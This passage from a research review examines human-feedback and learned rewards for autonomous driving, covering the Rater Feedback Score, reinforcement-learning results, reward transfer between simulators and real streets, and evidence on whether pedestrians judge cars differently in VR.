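Here s_rater is the person's rating, Δ_lng is how far the plan is ahead of or behind the rated path, Δ_lat is how far it is to the side, and each τ is a tolerance. At 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways after 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, to half these values at walking pace. A plan within the tolerances gets the full rating. Outside them, the score falls by a factor of ten for each additional multiple of the tolerance. The program takes the best of the three scores at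 each time, averages the two times, and replaces any result below 4 with 4.

Suppose a fast-moving car's plan follows a path that a rater gave 8 points, and the other two paths are far away. After 3 seconds the plan is 0.9 metres to the side of that path, which is within the tolerance, so it scores 8. After 5 seconds it is 2.7 metres to the side, or 1.5 times the tolerance, so it scores 8 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 2.5. The average is about 5.3.

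The lengthwise tolerance is large enough that a plan can get the same mark for stopping on a pedestrian crossing as for stopping in front of it. If the rated path stops 3 metres before the crossing and the plan stops 3 metres past its near edge, the two are 6 metres apart, which is within the 7.2 metres allowed after 5 seconds.

The minimum of 4 also hides differences between plans. A plan gets 4 if it turns the wrong way, if it is sensible but resembles none of the three rated paths, or if it exactly follows a path rated 1.

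Even so, the score improves on the usual open-loop measure, average displacement error, which is a plan's mean distance from the path the recorded car took. That measure penalises a car for passing an obstacle on the left if the recorded driver passed it on the right. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two measures among 19 entries to Waymo's public competition.

The supplement to *WOD-E2E* tests the ratings against simulated outcomes. In the Waymax simulator, the researchers made the car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted to it, then scored each path on collisions, progress, leaving the road and similar criteria. The Rater Feedback Score agreed with these scores on the best path 82% of the time, compared with 51% for displacement error. If each choice was among the three rated paths, guessing would be right 33% of the time.

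The researchers conclude that the score is a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety, but their test doesn't fully support this. The car could not replan, so the simulation tested the consequences of single plans rather than repeated planning. The test also used the same paths that people had rated, so the result mostly supports the raters' judgement. It doesn't show how well the formula scores plans that differ substantially from the rated ones, as it must do in training.

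### From rated scenes to new ones

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, used the score as a reward. Their model turns camera images and a navigation instruction into a five-second path. It first learned to imitate recorded driving from about 2.8 million examples, and then trained by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model proposes eight paths for a scene, and training makes a path more likely if its reward is above the group's average:

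$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

R̄ is the average reward of the eight paths and σ_R is their standard deviation. If seven paths score 6 and one scores 8, the better path gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others each get −0.38. If all eight are poor enough to get the minimum score of 4, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the ratings.

The ratings were a small part of the training. Only 479 scenes had them, with three rated paths in each. Another 15,000 scenes came from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded driving, and used its rule-based score. In a further 15,000 scenes, from an Nvidia dataset, the model was rewarded only for staying close to the recorded path. The researchers added this reward to the other scenes too, partly to stop the model from straying too far to get a high rating.

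| Test | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 479 rated training scenes, open-loop | Rater Feedback Score | 7.95 | 8.45 |
| Waymo's held-out test scenes, open-loop | Rater Feedback Score | 7.78 | 7.91 |
| AlpaSim simulator, closed-loop | Runs in which the car left the road | 24% | 12% |
| | Close encounters that were the car's fault | 12% | 11% |
| | All close encounters | 38% | 41% |
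| | Progress along the route | 54% | 48% |

On the training scenes, the model's final score was higher than the human drivers' 8.13. But it had trained on the ratings for those scenes, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show it generalises better than people do. On the held-out scenes, some of which come from cities that aren't in the training data, the gain was 0.13 points, about a quarter of the gain on the training scenes.

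In the training scenes, the average distance from the recorded paths over five seconds fell from 2.31 to 1.27 metres, but in the held-out scenes it stayed at about 2.7 metres. A good part of the higher score in training therefore probably came from learning what the recorded cars had done in those scenes.

It isn't certain that the ratings caused even the 0.13-point gain. The researchers do not report a held-out result for a model trained on the other two sources alone, or how much the score would vary if they repeated the training. In a separate comparison, changing the data for an earlier training stage moved the score by up to 0.08 points.

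The competition results support the same conclusion, but the evidence has similar gaps. One entry, Poutine, was also trained on the Rater Feedback Score and reached 7.99 on the held-out scenes, more than *Qwen-Drive-1.0*. AutoVLA, which was trained on displacement error, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues credit the choice of reward for Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning. But Poutine and AutoVLA were also trained on different driving data, so their final scores don't isolate the effect of the reward.

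In the closed-loop test, the car left the road half as often, but it covered less of its route and had slightly more close encounters overall. The researchers describe the car as safer but more conservative. AlpaSim's summary score can exaggerate the benefits of caution because it divides the distance travelled by the number of incidents. DriveWAM, another model in the comparison, got the second-best score when only at-fault incidents were counted, even though it often stood still or moved only briefly. DriveWAM came last when the score included all incidents.

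In these tests, the policy carried over, not the reward. The Rater Feedback Score needs three rated paths for every scene, so it can't be used as a reward in a scene that nobody has rated. To train a new car on other roads, a developer would have to hire raters again or train a reward model on the existing ratings.

### From recorded driving to a simulator

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, trained a reward model and used it elsewhere without retraining. The model takes a front-camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation instruction and a proposed path. It writes out its reasoning, then gives the path seven scores. The training images came from NAVSIM, whose recordings are part of the nuPlan dataset.

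The researchers mention no human raters when they describe how they made the labels. A program used NAVSIM's rules to calculate five scores, covering collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. For the sixth, another rule checked whether the path ended close enough, sideways, to where the recorded car went. The language model Qwen3.5 scored the seventh, legality: 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. It also wrote the explanations that the reward model learned to imitate.

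People influenced these labels only indirectly. Recordings of human driving supplied some of the paths and the reference for following instructions, and engineers chose the rules. Chen and colleagues argue that preferences alone can't capture everything a driving reward should measure, and they may be right. But because people influenced the labels only indirectly, the experiment tests whether a learned reward transfers to a new setting and doesn't test whether human judgement does.

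For training, they combined five of the scores with NAVSIM's formula:

$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC is the score for collisions, DAC for drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. A collision makes the product 0. A stationary car with full marks for everything except progress gets 7/12, or 0.58, and a perfect path gets 1. So a crash scores lower than staying parked, which was not true of most of the rewards in Knox and colleagues' audit.

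The reward formula does much worse on the audit's check of risk tolerance. If a car either completes a perfect path or crashes, setting off scores higher on average than not driving whenever the chance of success is above 58%. The formula therefore favours driving even if four attempts in ten end in a collision. A reward model that learned to predict the formula perfectly would have the same tolerance for risk.

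On 5,000 held-out samples, the model's predictions were correct 80.6% of the time for collisions, 81.2% for the drivable area and 97.6% for legality. But few of the paths broke the law, so always predicting "legal" would also have scored well on legality.

Chen and colleagues then used the model as the reward for a new driving agent on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The agent had first learned by imitation from Bench2Drive's data. The reward model had been trained only on real streets, but here it scored paths in computer-generated images.

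| Reward | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned reward model | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Rule-based formula | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-based formula plus the model's scores for legality and following instructions | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The learned reward gained 11.2 points, about three-quarters of the 14.8 gained with the rule-based formula. On NAVSIM, where it was trained, it produced only a little over half of the formula's gain for two similar drivers. The reward therefore did transfer, with no sign that it lost most of its value in the new setting, although the scales differ and the fractions aren't strictly comparable.

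The driver still failed on almost four routes in five, and its comfort score fell by more than half. The reward model's mistakes can't be the main reason for the loss of comfort, because the rule-based formula reduced comfort even more. Nearly every path in the training data had a perfect comfort score, so the reward may have done little to favour smooth paths over slightly rougher ones. Passengers might well have preferred the original car, but nobody surveyed any, and the driving score doesn't include their opinion.

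Another result suggests that the reward model is better at spotting poor paths than at choosing between good ones. The researchers had a different driver propose four paths in each NAVSIM scene. Letting the reward model choose among them raised the driver's score from 90.3 to 90.5, while always choosing the best path would have raised it to 93.0.

The direction of transfer also matters. The model went from real images to simulated ones, whereas a reward based on the Warwick ratings would have to go from a simulator to real streets. In CARLA, the rule-based formula is available as a fallback because a program can look up the exact position of every car and pedestrian, but on a real road the car has to work out those positions from its sensors.

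The closest example that started with people's own reactions is Cui and colleagues' transfer from a taxi game to a robot arm, which involved no real car.

### From a simulator to recorded streets

Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, went from the CARLA simulator to real recordings, which is the more useful direction. They wanted to train cars on existing recordings, but these rarely include rewards, so they wrote a program to add them. The scenario is a zebra crossing where a parked van may hide a pedestrian.

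Despite the "human-aligned" in the title, the reward is hand-written and learns nothing from people's judgements. It switches between two aims. If the program considers the scene safe, the car earns points for speed. If not, it loses points according to

$$g_{safe} = -\left(\zeta\,\frac{v^2}{d + \epsilon} + \eta\,\mathbf{1}(d = 0)\right)$$

where v is the car's speed, d is its distance from the pedestrian, ε prevents division by zero, and ζ and η set the penalties for approaching too fast and for a collision. Doubling the speed quadruples the first penalty, and halving the distance roughly doubles it. A separate term always penalises sudden changes of speed. The reward therefore includes the gap between car and pedestrian, which the Warwick reward left out.

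The switch depends on three signs of risk in the camera image: a pedestrian on the road, a crossing partly hidden by other vehicles, and a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. The program adds up the risks, converts the total into a probability and switches to the safety penalty if the probability exceeds 0.75.

In CARLA, the researchers labelled 22,101 recorded steps this way and trained cars on them with three learning algorithms. They compared these labels with a crude alternative, which kept CARLA's own rewards for half of the recorded episodes and set the rewards in the other half to zero. The table shows closed-loop results, over 100 runs each, for the hardest case, which had dense pedestrian traffic and a fully hidden crossing.

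| Learning algorithm | Program's labels: success / collision / timeout | Half the labels set to zero: success / collision / timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 91% / 3% / 6% | 89% / 0% / 11% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 42% / 0% / 58% | 38% / 1% / 61% |
| Behavioural proximal policy optimisation | 91% / 9% / 0% | 89% / 11% / 0% |

The choice of algorithm made far more difference than the choice of labels. With the same reward but different algorithms, one car usually got across, another waited until time ran out in most runs, and a third hit someone in nearly one run in ten. The program's labels had a clearer advantage in some other conditions, but the cars' behaviour is weak evidence for the quality of the reward.

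The researchers then applied the labelling program to 1,315 samples of real driving from Audi's public dataset, all from sequences with pedestrians crossing. One person looked at the same samples and marked those in which the car should yield or take extra care. The researchers calculated both sets of rewards with the same formula, so the two sets could differ only in the switch between speed and safety.

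| | Person marked it unsafe | Person marked it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Program marked it unsafe | 92 | 235 |
| Program marked it safe | 226 | 762 |

The program matched the person's judgement on only 28.9% of the 318 samples that the person considered unsafe. By these counts, it marked 327 samples as unsafe, or 25% of the total, though Asodia and colleagues give 341 elsewhere. Marking the same number at random would have matched the person's judgement on about 25% of the unsafe samples. The program's overall agreement with the person was 65%, while marking every sample as safe would have reached 76%.

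The two sets of rewards nevertheless had similar distributions, with medians near 0.5. This similarity is misleading because two labellers can mark about the same number of scenes as unsafe without agreeing on which ones, and the car learns from the individual labels.

Errors by the program caused some of the disagreements. In one sample, it missed a clearly visible pedestrian on the road. It checks the ten pixels bordering a pedestrian to determine whether they are standing on road or pavement, and Asodia and colleagues think painted road markings may have caused the error. It also doesn't account for pedestrians' direction or speed. In another sample, the program found a pedestrian behind a road sign whom the person had missed.

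Asodia and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because it used one annotator and little data. They add that a scene may be safe for the car's passengers but not feel safe to a pedestrian or cyclist. More annotators would show how much people disagree, which limits how well any program could match them. But a result this close to chance is discouraging for labels meant to reflect human judgement. The researchers also did not train a car on the Audi rewards, so the experiment was neither an open-loop nor a closed-loop test of driving.

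### On real roads

DriveIRL, a planner that the developer Motional presented in 2022, drove a car in real traffic in Las Vegas. It chose between possible paths with a scoring model learned from recorded human driving. This shows that a learned reward can control a real car, but the reward came from demonstrations rather than judgements, and the car drove in the city where those demonstrations were recorded.

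Ren and colleagues came closer to using human judgements by training their scorer on takeovers on public roads, but they tested the updated car only in simulation.

Companies that run driverless cars collect a great deal of human feedback without necessarily using it as a reward. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes an automated "Critic" that looks for undesirable driving on the road and in simulation, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. Engineers use its findings, along with comments from riders and communities, to identify driving that needs work. Waymo then gathers and labels the relevant data, retrains its models, and tests them in simulation and against its safety framework. Human experts also help decide whether a new version is ready for the road.

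In Waymo's account, human feedback helps decide what to fix and whether to release the result. Waymo also mentions reinforcement learning, but doesn't say whether riders' comments or experts' ratings supply the reward, or how the Critic learned what counts as undesirable. The company may be doing more than it describes. The article is also promotional and is weak evidence that any particular method works, because it includes no comparison with cars that don't use the method.

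The article says closed-loop simulation is necessary because traffic in a replayed recording does not react to what the car does. Waymo's own public ratings have the same weakness when developers use them to score plans. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that simulating realistic camera images for a closed-loop test would have required too much computing power.

None of this evidence comes from pedestrians' own judgements. Waymo's raters assessed paths on a screen, and the annotator of the Audi recordings decided when a car should yield to someone else.

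## Do people judge a simulated car as they would a real one?

Nobody has established whether people rank driving styles the same way in a simulator as on a road. Several teams have compared how pedestrians cross real and virtual streets, but they mostly measured crossing behavior, and they disagree on whether people take more or fewer risks in virtual reality (VR). A difference in how people judge the car would matter even if the learned reward transferred perfectly. If pedestrians approve of a late stop because a virtual car can't hurt them, a new car trained on their approval will stop late in front of real people and still receive a high reward.

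The Warwick students saw the whole crossing laid out flat on a screen, while someone at a real kerb sees the car almost head-on and has to judge its speed from how quickly it seems to grow. A VR headset restores the view from the kerb, but Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2021) note in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* that a narrow field of view and low resolution can make it harder to spot vehicles and estimate distances. They also cite evidence that people take more risks when they can't get hurt.

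### When a distorted judgement matters

If VR made everyone rate every car one point lower, the Warwick software would load different cars. A reward built on comparisons would not change, just as it doesn't depend on how strict a rater is.

But if VR distorts something people judge, such as speed, it can change which car they prefer. In an invented example, a pedestrian's discomfort is 1 point for every 10 km/h of the car's apparent speed, plus 1 point for each metre by which it comes closer than 3 metres. Car A passes at 30 km/h, 3 metres away. Car B passes at 20 km/h, 1.8 metres away.

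| | Discomfort from car A | Discomfort from car B | Preferred car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real road | 3.0 + 0 = 3.0 | 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2 | A |
| VR, where speeds seem 30% higher | 3.9 + 0 = 3.9 | 2.6 + 1.2 = 3.8 | B |

The pedestrian wants the same thing in both settings, but a reward learned from the VR comparison would teach cars to pass too close.

### The same crossing, real and virtual

For *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024), Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues built a virtual copy of a crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain and ran the same experiment on both, with 18 participants aged 24 to 62. An automated car approached at 30 km/h and, after a warm-up run, always stopped, braking either smoothly (0.9 m/s²) or aggressively (1.8 m/s²).

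From 30 km/h, the smooth stop takes about 39 metres and the aggressive one about 19. Participants waited with their backs to the road and turned round when the car was about 40 metres away. They saw the smooth car start braking almost at once, while the aggressive one kept its speed for another 2.5 seconds. In half the test runs, a light on the car turned from red to green during braking to show that it was yielding. Participants rated how safe they felt and how aggressive the braking seemed, each on a seven-point scale.

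This design can test whether the ranking changes, because it collects ratings of the same two braking styles in both settings. The main result, though, is about behaviour. Martín Serrano and colleagues report that people were more cautious and curious in VR, which affected their speed and decisions. If their caution increased equally with both braking styles, their ranking of the styles would not change.

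They also report that interfaces in VR significantly influenced people's behavior. If a green light reassures people more in a headset than on the street, they might prefer an aggressive car with the light to a smooth car without it in VR, but not on the street.

Eighteen people are enough to detect only strong preferences. At least 14 of them would have to favour the same braking style for the result to differ from chance at the usual 5% level. Even the "aggressive" braking was mild, at less than a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. Researchers can't ask people to walk in front of a real car that brakes dangerously late, so comparisons like this one can only cover fairly safe driving.

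*Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper about pedestrians and automated lorries, summarises a larger comparison by Angulo and colleagues (2023). They filmed 153 pedestrians at a marked crossing without signals in Virginia and tested 49 people in VR. The critical gap, roughly the shortest gap in traffic that a typical pedestrian will accept, was 5.12 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in VR. People in VR also waited longer, but their crossing speed did not differ significantly.

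At 30 km/h, the extra 1.88 seconds is about 16 metres of road. A designer who took the VR figure as the gap people need would make the car more cautious than necessary. However, the filmed pedestrians presumably had somewhere to be, while the VR participants were in a study and had less reason to hurry, so some of the difference may come from their motives rather than the headset.

Other comparisons had mixed results. Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), whom Tran and colleagues cite, found that people in VR crossed when the car was closer in time than in reality, which is riskier. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) describes a study by Bhagavathula and colleagues that found no significant difference in people's intention to cross or in how they perceived safety, risk and distance. But according to Tran and colleagues, participants in that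 study overestimated the speed of vehicles in VR. As the example of cars A and B shows, this is a concern because people can feel about as safe overall in both settings and still weigh speed against distance differently.

Walking speed is the behaviour that matches most consistently between VR and real streets. *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring* (2024) notes that Deb and colleagues found no difference between average speed in VR and published norms for real streets. This helps in modelling how long a crossing takes, but it may not show how people judge a car, since they can walk at their normal pace in front of one they dislike.

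There is even less evidence for busy streets. *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) explains that comparing real and virtual crossings with several vehicles and pedestrians is difficult because the real crossings are complex and potentially dangerous.

These studies support using VR to find large differences between driving styles. In the experiments that Tran and colleagues reviewed, early braking made pedestrians in VR more comfortable, while late, abrupt braking seemed aggressive and reduced their trust. A preference that strong and intuitive probably holds on the street too. There is much less reason to trust a narrow preference, especially between a slower car that passes closer and a faster one that keeps its distance, yet designers most need human feedback on such trade-offs.

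### What researchers have measured in VR

The review by Tran and colleagues covers 31 headset experiments published between 2010 and 2020. Participants physically crossed the virtual street in 23 of them and only indicated a response in the other eight. Researchers measured crossing behaviour in 24 experiments and perceived safety in 12. They asked about preferences, the kind of judgement required for a comparison-based reward, in only eight, and measured comfort or emotion in five.

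In 29 of the 31 experiments, participants dealt with one car at a time. Eighteen lacked a full description of how the car drove, including how it slowed down, which makes them hard for another team to repeat. The car followed a script in all but one experiment, by Camara and colleagues, in which it continually adjusted to the pedestrian's movements. So almost all of this evidence concerns cars that, unlike a trained agent, could not negotiate back and forth with a pedestrian who hesitated.

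VR studies of crossing behaviour generally have a few tens of participants, according to *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring*. Some of the experiments in the review compared children with adults or older people with younger ones, and one included people with impaired vision.

Pappas, Rutkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Game and Simulation Design for Studying Pedestrian-Automated Vehicle Interactions*, are more optimistic about simulators. They built a first-person pedestrian game and concluded that people's behaviour in it resembled real life closely enough to guide design choices, especially when their actions had consequences. This suggests that studies like Warwick's, where participants lost nothing in a collision, could easily be improved by adding a penalty. But losing a game or paying a small fine would still not frighten people as much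 as the risk of being run over.

### Preferences in the rain

Preferences can also vary within the same simulator. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, studied passengers in a German driving simulator with a moving cabin. Each passenger rode along a winding 5 km country road in four driving styles, in clear weather and in rain, and met four oncoming lorries on every drive. In the passive style, the car moved about 22 centimetres away from an oncoming lorry. In the sporty style, it barely moved over, cut corners more and allowed higher sideways acceleration. In the third style, it aimed for the centre of the lane, and in the fourth it replayed the participant's own steering, which the researchers had secretly recorded.

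The table shows some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Driving style | Trust in the system | Assesses situations well | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 3.95 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Centre of the lane | 3.89 | 3.94 | 4.16 |
| Participant's own driving | 3.55 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Sporty | 3.04 | 3.25 | 3.48 |

Rain and oncoming traffic both substantially affected passengers' comfort. Rain also lowered the sporty car's rating for assessing situations from 3.47 to 3.03. This car already had the lowest average, so rain probably widened the gap between driving styles without changing their order. A reward would still need weather as an input, because the size of the gap determines how much time a car should give up for a gentler ride.

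The simulator may partly explain the low ratings for participants' own driving. Haselberger and colleagues point out that people can drive less steadily in a simulator than on a road. They based the other three styles on recordings of real driving, but recorded the participants' own driving in the simulator. On a real road, participants might have steered more smoothly and their driving might have ranked higher. This is the most plausible example in these studies of a simulator changing which style people prefer.

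Ten of the 42 participants had to stop because of motion sickness, so the ratings come only from people who could tolerate the simulator.

Pedestrians seem to respond to bad weather as well. In the only one of the 31 experiments that varied the weather, people felt less comfortable, behaved more cautiously and relied more on sound on a rainy, foggy night than on a sunny day. A reward based only on feedback from sunny days would contain no information about how much more caution people want at night.

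### Experience and local customs

People's attitudes to automated cars can change within a single session. In Zou, Ogle and colleagues' *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), 50 people in VR crossed a multi-lane road with no crosswalk nearby to collect food from a restaurant. Some cars showed a yellow light and would yield if the pedestrian stepped into their path, while others showed a blue light and never yielded. After 27 trials, the average attitude to automated cars had risen from 2.92 to 3.80 on a five-point scale, and trust in their ability to detect and deal with pedestrians from 3.09 to 3.64.

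All participants had the same kind of session, so the experiment can't separate the effects of meeting the cars, being trained to understand the lights, and wanting to please the researchers. The questions were also about automated cars in general, not a particular way of driving. Still, a shift of almost a full point shows how much people's initial attitudes can change during an experiment. Habituation could have raised the Warwick ratings in the same way.

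Not everyone became more positive, and on one of the eight questions 15 of the 50 participants gave a lower score afterwards. People who felt more motion sickness also gained less trust in the cars' abilities, though this link was only just significant (p = 0.049). The data about the car therefore partly reflect discomfort from the headset.

Zou and colleagues also conclude that aggressive pedestrians are less likely to change their minds, but their evidence for this is weak. Their measure of past aggressive behaviour had no significant effect (p = 0.86). The conclusion seems to rest on a borderline effect on attitude (p = 0.07) for people who were willing to step out in front of the blue-light cars.

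Reig and colleagues interviewed 32 American pedestrians who had encountered automated cars on real streets. Those who knew less about the technology trusted it less. Deb and colleagues found in a questionnaire that men, younger people and city residents were more receptive to automated cars. Zou and colleagues, who describe both studies, found that neither age nor gender predicted how much their own participants' attitudes changed.

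Traffic customs may matter more to a reward than these general attitudes. Drivers in Germany and the Netherlands must yield at crosswalks, and Tran and colleagues note that researchers there chose unmarked roads so that participants would stay alert. In other places, people still watch out for cars at crosswalks. A car that slows down and waits to see who goes first might therefore seem polite in one country and threatening in another. A developer would have to ask people in both countries, because they would rank the car's behavior differently and better graphics would not remove the difference.

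### What the DLR study validated

*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), compared how 14 people drove on a simulated motorway with how they wanted an automated car to drive there. Both parts took place in the same simulator, a Volkswagen Golf cabin on a moving platform, so the "validation" in the title does not involve comparing a simulator with a road.

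Participants first drove by hand, then rode in the automated car and adjusted its driving on a touchscreen, for example by changing how closely it approached another car before overtaking. The researchers measured average speed, jerk, position in the lane and following distance in both parts. With the settings participants chose, the automated car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed more central in its lane and left larger gaps.

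This is evidence against the assumption, behind many personalised cars, that people want to be driven the way they drive. It agrees with the German passengers' preference for a passive car over a replay of their own steering, and it is a problem for any method that starts from recorded human driving, as Theiner and colleagues' method did. But participants could not set the lane position, so the automated car probably drove closer to the centre because of its steering program, not because they preferred it.

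Shah and colleagues go further and describe people's preferences as often *inversely* related to their own driving. They base this on cosine similarity, which is positive when two sets of measurements deviate from the average in the same direction and negative when they deviate in opposite directions. The result depends on which average they used. Suppose three people drive at 120, 130 and 140 km/h and choose 90, 100 and 110 km/h for the automated car. The faster drivers choose higher speeds for the car. But the average of all six speeds is 115, so everyone's own speed is above average and everyone's chosen speed is below it. The similarity, calculated from speed alone, would be negative for all three people. If the researchers averaged people's driving and preferences together in this way, the negative values may only show that nearly everyone wanted a gentler ride.

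### Replacing people with simulated pedestrians

Human participants are slow, expensive and inconsistent, so a developer might prefer to train a car with simulated pedestrians. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, from September 2026, describes one of the most complete simulated pedestrians. The pedestrian is rewarded with points for crossing and loses points for collisions and close passes. It also loses 0.02 points every tenth of a second, and a little for running or stepping back.

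The researchers gave the pedestrian some human limitations. It notices only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, and only within 70 metres. It misjudges their distance slightly, reconsiders its decision every 0.3 seconds and takes about a third of a second to act on a change of mind. Reinforcement learning then finds the behaviour that earns the most reward within these limits.

The researchers checked the trained pedestrian against ten patterns from studies of real people. For example, it hesitated more in heavy traffic, accepted a gap it had refused earlier if it had waited a long time, and sometimes turned back after stepping out. For most patterns, they tested only whether behaviour changed in the right direction. Where they had detailed human data, on accepting gaps and on crossing in front of yielding cars, the trends matched but the exact timings did not. The evidence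 for one pattern, more running in heavier traffic, was weak (p < 0.1).

Over 10,000 test runs, a vehicle hit the pedestrian 7.5% of the time. CARLA's standard pedestrian did much worse, at 23.3%, but one collision in every 13 attempts is still far from human. The reward helps explain this. A successful crossing earns 45 points before time costs, being hit loses 120, and waiting on the kerb until the minute runs out loses 12. If the pedestrian had to choose between crossing now and never crossing, the two would be worth the same when

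$$45\,(1-p) - 120\,p = -12, \qquad p = \frac{57}{165} \approx 0.35$$

where p is the chance of being hit. This leaves out discounting and the smaller terms. So the reward favours stepping out even when about one attempt in three ends in a collision. In practice the pedestrian can usually wait for a better gap, but no real person values a crossing this way. The numbers are a designer's choices that produce reasonably lifelike walking.

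This is why the model can't replace the people who judge a car. Developers can use it to test whether a pedestrian would stop, run or turn back in response to a new driving style. They could also use the simulated pedestrian's total reward to rate the car, but then the car would learn a penalty of 3 points for passing within 3 metres of someone because an engineer chose that number, and human feedback was meant to replace such guesses.

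The model's behaviour would also be a poor measure of approval. Both real people and the model are more willing to cross in front of a faster car when the time gap is the same. A car 5 seconds away is 42 metres off at 30 km/h and 69 metres off at 50 km/h, and the extra distance seems to reassure people. A program that counted each crossing as approval of the car's driving would infer that pedestrians want cars to speed up.
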